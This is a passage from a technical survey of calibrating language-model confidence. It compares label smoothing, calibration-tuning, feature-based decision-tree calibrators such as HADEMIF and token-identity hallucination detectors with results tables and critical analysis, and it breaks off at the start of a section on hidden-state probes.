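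Lamb and colleagues argue that a single temperature, though cruder, works better because it has to suit the answer as a whole. A separate multiplier for each token can lower the probability of a word that carries the meaning and raise that of a common one, whereas a single temperature keeps the model's ranking of tokens at every position. A temperature per token also keeps that ranking, but it requires an extra layer with millions of parameters. They think this layer lowers its loss by fitting punctuation and other filler tokens, which are plentiful but don't indicate whether the answer is right. They report that its training loss was often close to zero, although its results on new questions were worse.

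The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. If the reference token isn't the model's top choice, no temperature can give it more than half of the probability, so it adds at least 0.69 to the log loss. The average loss can approach zero only if the reference token is nearly always the top choice. That could happen on SQuAD, but on Natural Questions, where the models are right between 33% and 43% of the time, it would take a great many easy tokens to bring the average that low. Refitting the layer without the filler tokens in the loss would test the argument directly, but Lamb and colleagues don't report such a test.

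Lamb and colleagues also didn't test Platt scaling or isotonic regression on the final confidence. Those methods learn directly from correctness labels, which Lamb and colleagues used only to choose between settings by Brier score, not in the loss that fits the temperatures. Generating the ten answers takes most of the computation, so adding either method after the answers are clustered would take almost no more. In a test with Llama on Natural Questions, calibration improved as the number of answers grew from 5 to about 10 and changed little beyond that, while AUROC stayed about the same.

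## Label smoothing and training the model to judge itself

The calibrators described so far leave the model's weights fixed. Label smoothing changes the weights by altering the targets that the model learns to predict, so it isn't a post-hoc method, but it is the training-time method that papers usually compare with post-hoc calibrators.

### The smoothed target

Ordinary training gives the right token a target of 1 and every other token a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a share β of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary. If y is the right token, the target for token k is

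$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

and the loss for one position is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k = -(1-\beta)\log p_y - \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

With the usual β of 0.1 and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the right token's target is about 0.90, and each of the others gets about 0.000003. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the right token's logit is about 12.6 above every other logit.

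Under the ordinary loss, increasing the right token's logit lead over the others always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing its probability towards 1. The smoothed loss is 1.36 at a lead of 12.6 but rises to 2.00 at a lead of 20, where the right token has a probability of 0.9999. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, prove that the extra term stays within a fixed margin of the average distance between the top logit and the others, so smoothing roughly penalises that distance.

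Label smoothing lowers the model's confidence by about the same proportion whether or not the model knows the fact. If a model fitted the smoothed targets exactly, a token that is always right, such as "iot" after "George El", would get 0.90 instead of 1, and a token that is right half the time would get 0.45 instead of 0.50. A reduction of about a tenth is far too small to correct a model that gives 0.90 to answers that are right 30% of the time. Smoothing may do more good by stopping the model from becoming almost certain of text it has memorised.

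### The test on CaT

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with β = 0.1 on the CaT training sets. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each short-answer task had at most about 2,000 training examples, and they trained on these for ten epochs.

| Task | acc@50 before | acc@50 after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.288 | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.186 |
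| SciQ | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.391 |
| TriviaQA | 0.500 | 0.302 | 0.112 | 0.184 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.314 | 0.181 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| WikiQA | 0.388 | 0.273 | 0.075 | 0.155 |
| BioGen | 0.347 | 0.334 | 0.169 | 0.196 |
| WikiGen | 0.876 | 0.860 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| QAMPARI | 0.193 | 0.180 | 0.290 | 0.213 |

Across the five tasks with phrase or sentence answers, average ECE rose from 0.118 to 0.210, and average acc@50 fell from 0.451 to 0.235. SciQ accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise in ECE.

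The answers themselves probably got worse, at least on SciQ. There, the original model's 500 most confident answers include 382 right ones, and the smoothed model's include only 106. If both models had given the same answers, at least 276 right ones would have to be in the smoothed model's less confident half. That half would be at least 55% accurate, against 21% for the more confident half, so the model's confidence would have to be strongly inverted. More likely by far, the smoothed model wrote new answers and got most of them wrong. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues don't say which model wrote the answers. On the other tasks, the drops are small enough that a worse ranking of the same answers could in principle explain them.

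Liu and colleagues suspect the model overfitted its small training sets. SciQ's reference answers average 1.5 tokens, so 2,000 of them contain only about 3,000 tokens. On the three long-answer tasks, where the training texts were accurate claims the model itself had written, acc@50 fell by no more than 0.016. This fits their suspicion, since training a model on its own text changes it less.

The test has no run with the same fine-tuning but without smoothing, so it can't separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version of HADEMIF, a calibrator by Zhou and colleagues, used the same LoRA rank and learning rate for half as many passes, and its acc@50 on SciQ was 0.766. So fine-tuning on this scale doesn't necessarily ruin the answers, although HADEMIF also trains on a different loss. Zhou and colleagues repeat the label smoothing figures and conclude that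 the method is unsuited to fine-tuning language models, but one uncontrolled run isn't enough to support that conclusion.

### Instruction tuning with and without smoothing

Huang, Lu and Zeng ran the missing comparison, though on a different kind of task. They instruction-tuned three models, which means training them on a broad collection of instructions with suitable responses. They used three such collections (Alpaca, Tulu 3 and OpenHermes), with and without smoothing at 0.1. The table gives ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with it.

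| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

They also tested the models on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, two other multiple-choice sets. In all 27 combinations of model, collection and test, smoothing lowered ECE and never reduced accuracy by more than 0.010. One pair of HellaSwag results for Gemma is identical to Mistral's, which may be a copying error.

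Label smoothing made little difference to Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The proposed reason is that small models with large vocabularies cannot easily become overconfident. A smaller hidden state limits how far one logit can rise above the others, and a larger vocabulary requires a larger gap to reach the same probability. If the other logits are equal, giving one token a probability of 0.90 requires a gap of 12.6 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 14.7 with one of 256,000.

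Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this account well. It has a short hidden state (2,304 numbers) and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident model without smoothing and improved the most with smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, a function in Gemma 2 that limits the size of the logits. But by their formula, smaller logits should make overconfidence harder, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

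Label smoothing can also increase memory use, because the smoothed loss includes a term for every token in the vocabulary. With compiled PyTorch code, smoothing doubled the memory needed to compute the loss and its gradients for 8,192 tokens, from about 8,000 to 16,000 megabytes. Huang and colleagues wrote a program that does the same computation in 1,164 megabytes with or without smoothing.

In a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, an overlapping team (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to other languages. They tested three models on two sets of translated MMLU-style questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. Tuning on data from widely used languages also raised confidence in languages absent from that data. In Yoruba, for example, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate,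 and smoothing removed much of the excess confidence.

Average ECE was lower with smoothing in all twelve comparisons, but by varying amounts. For Gemma 2 2B tuned on OpenHermes, ECE fell from 0.317 to 0.044 on the 42-language set. For Llama 3.1 8B tuned on the same data, it fell only from 0.159 to 0.153 on the 29-language set, where questions have up to ten options. On the 42-language set, the smoothed models were close to the base models, whose ECE was between 0.023 and 0.051, so smoothing there mostly prevented instruction tuning from worsening calibration. Heavy smoothing can also reduce accuracy, according to the follow-up.

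These two studies reach the opposite conclusion about smoothing when it is part of broad instruction tuning. The collapse on SciQ therefore probably came from the fine-tuning set-up rather than from smoothing itself. The studies don't show that smoothing helps with free-text factual answers, because every test was multiple choice. A model that picks among given options can't invent a name, and its confidence is a probability over those options only.

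### Smoothing and the ranking of answers

Lower ECE also doesn't guarantee better filtering. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image models from scratch and varied only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing made confidence worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, and more smoothing did more harm. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, the smoothed models had to reject almost every prediction to keep the error rate among accepted ones to 1%. When the models accepted most predictions, smoothing sometimes gave slightly fewer errors.

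Their explanation concerns the push that each training step gives to the top logit. If the top class is right with true probability r, smoothing adds a downward push of

$$\beta\left(r-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With β = 0.1 and a large K, the downward push on the top logit is about 0.095 when r is 0.95 and 0.030 when r is 0.30. Smoothing therefore lowers the top logit most where the prediction is most likely to be right. A model that fitted its data perfectly would still rank its predictions correctly, because 0.9r plus a constant rises with r. In real models, which fit some regions of the data much better than others, the uneven push can put wrong predictions above right ones.

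Xia and colleagues found that post-hoc rescaling of each example's logits by their overall size largely repairs the damage from label smoothing. The rescaling lowers confidence more where the top logit is high. Most of their evidence comes from images, so the size of the effect in language models is uncertain. On SciQ, cov@90 fell from 21.1% to 0.3% after smoothing. This looks like the same problem, but a model that gets most answers wrong would have low coverage anyway.

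### Smoothing only where the model is wrong

A more selective loss avoids lowering confidence everywhere. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, apply a uniform target only at positions where the model's top token is wrong. With α between 0 and 1 as the weight of that part, the selective smoothing loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\log p_y & \text{if the top token is } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

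Adaptive temperature scaling uses this loss to fit its network. The second case of the loss doesn't depend on the right token, so it can't teach a model the correct answer. The loss still suits this purpose, because adjusting a temperature can't teach the answer either.

The ordinary log loss can improve even when the model becomes more confident in a wrong token. Suppose the top token is wrong and has a probability of 0.30, the right token has 0.28, and a hundred others share the remaining 0.42 equally. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the right token to 0.46, which improves the log loss, but it also raises the wrong token to 0.53. Selective smoothing avoids this because raising the temperature always lowers its loss when the top token is wrong.

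The weight α determines how far confidence drops. If the top token is right with probability r and all the other tokens have equal logits, the loss is lowest when the top token's probability is approximately

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,r}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha\,(1-r)}$$

With α = 0.5 this equals r, which is perfect calibration. For r = 0.7, α = 0.1 gives 0.95 and α = 0.6 gives 0.61. Real logits don't match this exactly, but the results move in the same direction. For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, ECE was 0.197 with α = 0.1, 0.125 with 0.5 and 0.113 with 0.6. Xie and colleagues kept 0.5 because 0.6 did worse on TriviaQA.

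They also compared losses for fitting the same network. The uncalibrated model had an ECE of 0.298 on MMLU. The log loss reduced this to 0.226, uniform label smoothing at its best rate of 0.3 to 0.149, and selective smoothing to 0.125. Uniform smoothing gave most of selective smoothing's improvement over the log loss. It also avoided the risk seen on SciQ, because a temperature leaves the top token at each position unchanged.

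### Calibration-tuning

Neither form of smoothing asks the model to assess a whole answer. Calibration-tuning, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024, does. The model first answers questions whose correct answers are known, and a grader marks each response. Further training then teaches the model to judge whether its own response agrees with the true answer. If c is the probability it gives to "yes" and y is the mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the natural loss is

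$$-\bigl[y\log c+(1-y)\log(1-c)\bigr]$$

Training a model to predict whether its own answers are correct uses a strictly proper loss. The resulting signal resembles P(True), except that the model has been trained on answers graded for correctness. Unlike label smoothing, this training can raise confidence on questions the model answers correctly and lower it on questions it gets wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested calibration-tuning on CaT with Llama 2 7B. Across the five short-answer tasks, average ECE was 0.075, compared with 0.118 for the original model and 0.112 with temperature scaling. Average acc@50 rose from 0.451 to 0.476, and average Brier score improved from 0.206 to 0.189.

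The averages combine very different results across tasks. More than half of the reduction in ECE came from Natural Questions, where it fell from 0.171 to 0.051. Acc@50 rose from 0.314 to 0.386 on TruthfulQA and from 0.388 to 0.441 on WikiQA, but those test sets are small, and the WikiQA gain amounts to about six answers. Acc@50 hardly changed on SciQ and fell from 0.500 to 0.482 on TriviaQA. Zhou and colleagues used calibration-tuning as a baseline for their own method, so a team with more reason to optimize it might get better results.

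Training a model to judge its answers seems to work better than training it to refuse. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples that include refusals, so that it declines questions it can't answer. In the same test, R-Tuning had an average ECE of 0.163 and an acc@50 of 0.428, both worse than the original model's. Zhou and colleagues point out that its confidence takes only two values, which limits how finely it can rank answers.

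Calibration-tuning gives one score for a whole response, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of the biography and paragraph tasks, where each claim needs its own confidence. It also changes the model's weights, which could change its answers. An engineer can avoid this by generating answers with the original model and using the tuned copy only to score them. With LoRA, both can share the same base weights, since switching off the added matrices restores the original model. The tuned copy is then a post-hoc calibrator, though it has far more parameters than temperature scaling and each answer needs a second pass through the model.

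## Calibrators built on features of the model's output

Temperature and Platt scaling rescale a single confidence signal. A calibrator can also learn from data how to combine several numbers computed from the model's output, which Zhou and colleagues call prediction characteristics. The main reason to do so is to improve discrimination, the separation of correct answers from incorrect ones. Rescaling a single confidence leaves the answers in the same order, but adding a second feature can rank an incorrect answer below a correct one that had the same confidence.

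### What the features measure

Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.60 on two questions. On the first, one rival token has the remaining 0.40. On the second, four rivals have 0.10 each. The maximum probability is the same, but other features tell the two cases apart. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The top-1 margin is the gap between the two most probable tokens. The top-10 margin is the average gap across all 45 pairs of the ten most probable tokens.

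| Feature | One rival at 0.40 | Four rivals at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Top-1 margin | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Top-10 margin | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The model is more confident on the first question when measured by entropy or the top-10 margin, because only two tokens have much probability. The top-1 margin is larger on the second question, where the top token is far more likely than any other. The calibrator has to learn from examples which of these measures better predicts a correct answer.

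*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) defines a similar set of features for a calibrator called TLCC. One is entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which makes entropies comparable across models with different vocabulary sizes. Another is the gap between the top two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The gaps in the example are 0.41 and 1.79.

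Zhou and colleagues also use the smallest and the average value in the probability vector. The average carries no information because it is the same for every question. The probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the vocabulary size, or about 0.00003 for Llama 2.

The logit norm is the length of the logit vector, or the square root of the sum of the squared logits. Zhou and colleagues include it because a large norm may mean that the hidden state aligns well with the output layer's weights. But adding the same number to every logit changes the norm without changing any probability. The *Middlemarch* logits of 3.0, 2.3 and 1.2 have a norm of 3.97, and adding 10 to each raises the norm to 21.1. The norm may still be informative within one model, but a threshold learned on one model has no clear meaning for another.

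Agreement between sampled responses is the only feature in the set that needs more than one answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ordinary self-consistency over ten samples. Zhou and colleagues instead take three responses and average the cosine between their logit vectors u:

$$s = \frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(u^i,u^j), \qquad B=3$$

Cosine similarity has the same weakness as the norm. The logit vectors (3.0, 2.3, 1.2) and (1.2, 2.3, 3.0) rank three tokens in opposite orders and have a cosine of 0.79. Adding 10 to every logit raises the cosine to 0.99 without changing the token probabilities.

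It's also unclear which logits Zhou and colleagues compare. A frozen model computes identical logits from identical text, so three samples from the same prompt have the same logits at the first token of the answer, even if they then name three different people. Because SciQ answers are very short, this would make the feature nearly constant on that dataset. The formula gives one value per question, but their worked examples list a different value for each of three answers to the same question, so the actual calculation probably differed somewhat from the formula.

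Neither version detects the repeated mistakes seen earlier with DeepSeek and Sonnet. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues drew ten answers from Llama 3 8B for each TriviaQA question and grouped the wrong ones by meaning. On some questions all ten answers were wrong but varied in meaning, while on others the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, which the paper calls "stably wrong".

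### Boosted decision trees

Jiang and colleagues tried feature-based calibration before chatbots were common. Their calibrator's inputs were the model's raw confidence, the entropy over the candidate answers, the perplexity of the question (a measure of how unlikely its text is under the model), and the lengths of the question and answer.

They combined these with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the raw confidence is above 0.8 and then whether the entropy is below 0.3, and each path ends in a leaf that holds a number. Boosting adds trees in turn, each fitted to reduce the loss that the earlier ones leave. The confidence comes from the sum of the numbers f that the trees assign to an answer x:

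$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k f_k(x)}}$$

If three trees contribute 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3, the sum is 1.0 and the confidence is 0.73. Jiang and colleagues limited each tree to four successive tests, and so to at most sixteen leaves. They trained the trees with log loss on held-out questions whose answers had been marked right or wrong. For comparison, they fitted a temperature on the same questions.

The table gives the ECE. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 fine-tuned on many question sets. The "fitting sets" are the datasets that supplied the calibration questions, and all the other rows use different datasets. In extractive questions, the answer is a span of a given passage.

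| Model | Questions | Before | Temperature | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA 3B | multiple choice, fitting sets | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| UnifiedQA 3B | multiple choice, other sets | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| UnifiedQA 3B | multiple choice, harder set | 0.144 | 0.075 | 0.088 |
| UnifiedQA 3B | extractive, other sets | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| UnifiedQA 11B | multiple choice, other sets | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
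| UnifiedQA 11B | multiple choice, harder set | 0.107 | 0.098 | 0.108 |
| BART | multiple choice, other sets | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2 large | multiple choice, other sets | 0.123 | 0.067 | 0.080 |

A single temperature beats the trees in seven of the eight rows, and the trees win the other by only 0.004. In four of the rows the trees do not improve on the uncorrected confidence, and for the 11B model on the other multiple-choice sets they nearly double the error. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that correcting the confidence afterwards helps on all datasets.

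One possible reason is that text length and perplexity differ between datasets, so the trees may learn which dataset a question comes from and apply a correction that doesn't work on other datasets. This can't be the only reason, because the trees also did badly on the datasets they were fitted on. Jiang and colleagues don't report results with individual features left out, so we can't tell from the table whether these two features are responsible.

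These ECE values also aren't comparable with those for free-text answers. Jiang and colleagues binned every candidate, so a question with four options contributes four confidence scores, at least three of them for wrong options. They report no AUROC, the measure that extra features are most likely to improve.

### The decision tree in HADEMIF

HADEMIF uses a different kind of tree, which Zhou and colleagues call the Deep Dynamic Decision Tree. It takes the eight features at each token as input and outputs an estimated probability of hallucination. This estimate determines how strongly a second network adjusts the logits. The design adapts the tree in *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales, 2018), which was designed to be trained by gradient descent like a neural network.

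An ordinary tree sorts a value into one bin or another, and such a jump has no useful gradient. The neural version uses soft bins. For n cut points β in increasing order, it computes n + 1 scores from the value x and applies softmax with a softness τ:

$$\psi(x)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{wx+b}{\tau}\right),\quad w=[1,2,\dots,n+1],\quad b=[0,\,-\beta_1,\,-\beta_1-\beta_2,\dots]$$

The score of each bin minus the score of the bin below it equals x minus the cut point between the two bins, so the higher bin has the larger score exactly when x is above that cut point.

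For a value of 0.4, cut points of 0.33 and 0.66, and a softness of 0.1, the three bins' scores are 0.4, 0.8 − 0.33 = 0.47, and 1.2 − 0.99 = 0.21. Dividing by 0.1 and applying softmax gives weights of about 0.32, 0.64 and 0.05. The value belongs to the middle bin, but nearly a third of the weight goes to the bin below. With a softness of 0.01, the middle bin would get a weight of about 0.999.

Yang and colleagues fix the number of cut points in advance. Zhou and colleagues let training choose it for each feature j:

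$$c_j=\lceil C\,\sigma(v_j)\rceil$$

Here C is the largest number of cut points allowed (they recommend four), σ is the S-shaped logistic function, v is a trained parameter, and the brackets mean rounding up. A v of 0 gives two cut points and a v of 2 gives four. Rounding has no gradient either, so training ignores the rounding when computing how to change v. The formula never gives zero, so every feature, including the constant average, keeps at least one cut point.

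A Kronecker product then combines the bins, which means multiplying every bin weight of one feature by every bin weight of the next. If a second feature has two bins with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the example above gives six leaves:

| | First feature, low (0.32) | Middle (0.64) | High (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feature, low (0.9) | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Second feature, high (0.1) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

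Finally, a linear classifier gives each leaf two trained scores, one for "hallucination" and one for "not". The tree takes a weighted average of these scores over all leaves and converts it into a probability.

Zhou and colleagues train the tree and the second network together, without labels for which answers are right or wrong, by minimising the language model's loss on reference answers after the adjustment. The tree's output therefore rises where a stronger adjustment makes the reference token more probable. These cases probably overlap with the model's errors, but the training does not make an output of 0.7 mean a 70% chance of an error.

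### Too many leaves to read

Zhou and colleagues present the tree as interpretable because each leaf corresponds to a rule about the features. Eight features with four cut points each make 5⁸, or 390,625, leaves. The training set for Natural Questions has about 2,000 questions with answers averaging 2.2 tokens, or about 4,400 tokens in total. Even if each token had its own leaf, about 99% of the leaves would be empty.

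The learned tree is smaller than the maximum but still large. Its published rules divide agreement into five bins and five other features into four each, giving 5,120 combinations. The rules omit the smallest and average probabilities, but each of those has at least two bins, so the tree has at least 20,480 leaves. Yang and colleagues had already warned that the design doesn't scale with the number of features. They also observed that the number of leaves containing data grows much more slowly than the total.

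Soft binning also makes the tree harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues set the softness to 0.1. With cut points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a feature value of exactly 0.5 then gives its own bin only 56% of the weight. If all eight features equal 0.5, the answer's most probable leaf gets about 1% of the weight, and the output is an average over thousands of leaves. A single rule therefore explains very little of the tree's output for any particular answer. However, neighbouring leaves learn from the same examples, so the tree is less likely to memorise its training data than the number of leaves suggests.

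The structure is also closer to a grid than to a tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that the Kronecker product prevents a path from splitting on the same feature again at a different threshold. An ordinary tree could use one entropy threshold when agreement is low and another when it is high, but here the same cut points apply everywhere.

### What the tree learned

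Zhou and colleagues give fifty example rules. The table shows three of them, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Agreement | Entropy | Top-1 margin | Top-10 margin | Maximum probability | Logit norm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.23 | 0.80 or more | 0.31–0.53 | below 0.38 | 0.29–0.61 | below 0.25 | hallucination |
| 0.67–0.85 | 0.16–0.55 | below 0.31 | below 0.38 | below 0.29 | 0.25–0.44 | hallucination |
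| 0.44–0.67 | below 0.16 | 0.85 or more | 0.88 or more | 0.84 or more | 0.44–0.65 | not |

The first rule is unsurprising. In the second, agreement is fairly high but the model's probabilities are low, and in the third the reverse is true. In both, the decision follows the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues take such cases as evidence that no single feature is enough.

The fifty rules don't support this. A single threshold of 0.61 on the maximum probability gives the same decision as 49 of them, while the best threshold on agreement matches only 37. But the rules are a small selection, and some may cover many answers and others none. For example, one rule combines a maximum probability of at least 0.84 with an entropy in the top fifth of the scale, and few if any real tokens can have both. These matches therefore don't prove that the other features are useless.

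Zhou and colleagues get a quite different ranking of the features. They measure importance by information gain, which is how much a split reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is true. If half of all answers are false, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A split into two equal groups, one 90% false and the other 10% false, lowers it to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. Agreement has the highest gain, followed by entropy and the margins. But information gain tends to favour features with more bins, and agreement has five bins while the others have four. The features also overlap so much that a high gain for one doesn't show how much it adds to the rest.

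Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence for agreement in their test of self-consistency alone as a confidence score. For Llama 2 7B, self-consistency raised acc@50 from 0.288 to 0.340 on Natural Questions and from 0.388 to 0.628 on WikiQA, but lowered it from 0.500 to 0.446 on TriviaQA and from 0.764 to 0.744 on SciQ.

One of their worked cases makes the argument for combining features well. Asked for the setting of the book *Hoot*, GPT-2 XL gave three answers:

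| Answer | Maximum probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Florida (correct) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Sumterville | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Pennsylvania, Singapore | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Each feature alone would fail to rule out one of the false answers, but together they easily separate the correct answer from the false ones. The paper gives six such cases and doesn't explain how they were chosen.

### How well the tree detects errors

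Zhou and colleagues tested the tree's output as a detector on answers from LLaMA 7B. They compared it with perplexity, entropy averaged over the answer's length, and lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled answers share. The table gives AUROC under two ways of marking answers.

| Score | Natural Questions, sentence similarity | Natural Questions, ROUGE-L | TriviaQA, sentence similarity | TriviaQA, ROUGE-L |
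|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.740 | 0.747 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.834 | 0.832 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.738 | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.840 |
| HADEMIF's tree | 0.772 | 0.776 | 0.843 | 0.842 |

On Natural Questions, the tree leads perplexity by 0.032 under sentence similarity. On TriviaQA the lead is 0.007, and under ROUGE-L the tree leads lexical similarity by only 0.002. With 1,000 test questions, half of them answered correctly, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.84 is about 0.013, so a gap of 0.002 is no evidence of a difference, even for scores compared on the same answers. The tree was also trained on questions, whereas the other three scores need no training.

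Tests of graders have shown that ROUGE-L can favour confidence scores that fall as answers get longer, and this comparison includes no grades from a language model judge. The results still suggest that the tree's output carries some information about errors, even though the tree was trained without correctness labels.

A second test compared learned numbers of cut points with a fixed four per feature, both within the full HADEMIF method. On Natural Questions, the learned version had an ECE of 0.034 against 0.045 and an acc@50 of 0.315 against 0.311. On SciQ, its ECE was 0.083 against 0.084 and its acc@50 was 0.760 against 0.754. The acc@50 gains amount to two or three answers in 500. A comparison with boosted trees or logistic regression, fitted on the same eight features to answers marked right or wrong, would have been more useful. Zhou and colleagues didn't include one, so it's unknown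 whether the more elaborate tree is worth using.

### The cost of sampling

All the features except agreement take little extra computation, since the model computes its logits anyway, but agreement requires generating more answers. Zhou and colleagues report that in each training step with Llama 2 7B, extracting the features takes as long as updating the model with LoRA, and that this time would be negligible without agreement. Updating the tree and the second network takes 0.9% as long as the LoRA update.

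Sampling several responses adds computation to every question. HADEMIF uses three responses. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), which estimates confidence in automated marking, counts one model call for token probabilities and five for self-consistency. For short factual answers, computation can grow by less than the number of calls does, because a system can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every sample. For biographies and other long texts, computation grows nearly in proportion to the number of responses.

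*Trust in One Round* (2026) passes the text through an encoder once, computes descriptors of its internal structure, such as Fourier features, and feeds them to a small set of shallow boosted trees. It needs no repeated sampling, and the paper reports much lower latency and computation than a method that draws ten samples.

### Newer combinations

Simple calibrators need far fewer examples than HADEMIF's leaf count might suggest. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) averages token probabilities in various ways on mathematics questions, then applies Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Both methods generally reduced calibration error on questions of the same kind, and isotonic regression was often effective with as few as 50 examples. That is surprisingly few for isotonic regression, and the result may not hold for factual questions.

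If so little data can correct the scale, extra features must improve discrimination to be worth adding. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) separate the effect on scale from the effect on discrimination, although their task was writing calls to software tools, not answering factual questions. They decode a preliminary output from each of the model's layers and measure how similar it is to the final one, on the theory that an answer that emerges gradually is more trustworthy than one that changes in the last few layers. A logistic regression or a random forest (an average of many decision trees) then combines these similarities with the raw confidence. They trained this calibrator on 1,500 calls and tested it on 750.

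The "rescaled" column below is a smoothed version of the lookup table, fitted to the raw confidence alone. Utility is the average score of an agent that makes a call only if its confidence is high enough. The agent gains a point for each correct call and loses points for each wrong one, with the score averaged over all penalty levels.

| Model | Smoothed ECE, raw | Rescaled | With features (forest) | Utility, rescaled | Utility, with features (forest) |
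|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.184 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.229 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.312 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.095 |

Rescaling alone was enough for calibration, and adding the features did not improve it further. The features did improve utility for all three models, because better-separated confidences let the agent make more of the correct calls and fewer of the wrong ones.

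No combination of features computed from probabilities alone can show which tokens the model is choosing between. Suppose a model is split 60 to 40 between "George" and "Mary" as the first name of *Middlemarch*'s author, and between "George" and "Charlotte" in the same proportion on another question. The features are identical, but in the first case both names can lead to a correct answer (George Eliot or Mary Ann Evans). In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) therefore give their detector, GURI, the ten most probable tokens at each step along with their probabilities. GURI identifies each token by a fixed vector of random numbers and uses a small transformer to predict from the whole sequence whether the answer is factual.

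GURI was tested on three open models, which answered HotpotQA and TriviaQA from memory and Natural Questions with the relevant text supplied. The best simple statistic of the token probabilities had a mean AUROC of 0.602. LOS-Net, a learned detector that uses token probabilities but not token identities, reached 0.721, and GURI reached 0.791. On GPT-4.1, which exposes only its top tokens and their probabilities, the mean was 0.674 with LOS-Net and 0.718 with GURI, although GURI was slightly worse on TriviaQA (0.718 against 0.725).

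These gains are much larger than those of HADEMIF's tree over perplexity, but they may not come from the source the *Middlemarch* example suggests. Random identifiers contain no information about meaning, so the detector can recognize synonyms only if it learns them from its training answers. Pretrained word vectors, which do encode similarity, worked no better. GURI may instead be learning that certain tokens tend to appear among the candidates when a model is about to make a mistake. That would still be useful, but it might depend more on the kind of question. Goldshtein and colleagues report ranking rather than calibration error as their main result, so GURI's output may still need rescaling before anyone reads it as a probability.

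## Probes that read confidence from hidden states

Entropy, margins and similar features reduce the model's output to a handful of numbers. A probe takes the hidden state itself, a vector of several thousand numbers, and learns from marked answers which combination of them goes with a correct answer. The basic probe is a logistic function of the hidden state h:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

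The vector w holds one trained weight for each entry of h, and b is a trained shift. The probe is Platt scaling with thousands of inputs instead of one. If h had only three entries (0.5, −1.2 and 2.0), with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a shift of −0.3, the weighted sum plus the shift would be 1.2 and the confidence would be 0.77.

Training the probe minimises the log loss against the marks, as calibration-tuning does, but the language model stays frozen. Once the model has computed its hidden states, the probe takes almost no extra compute to run. However, it needs access to those states, which text-only interfaces don't provide.

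### Layer, position and form

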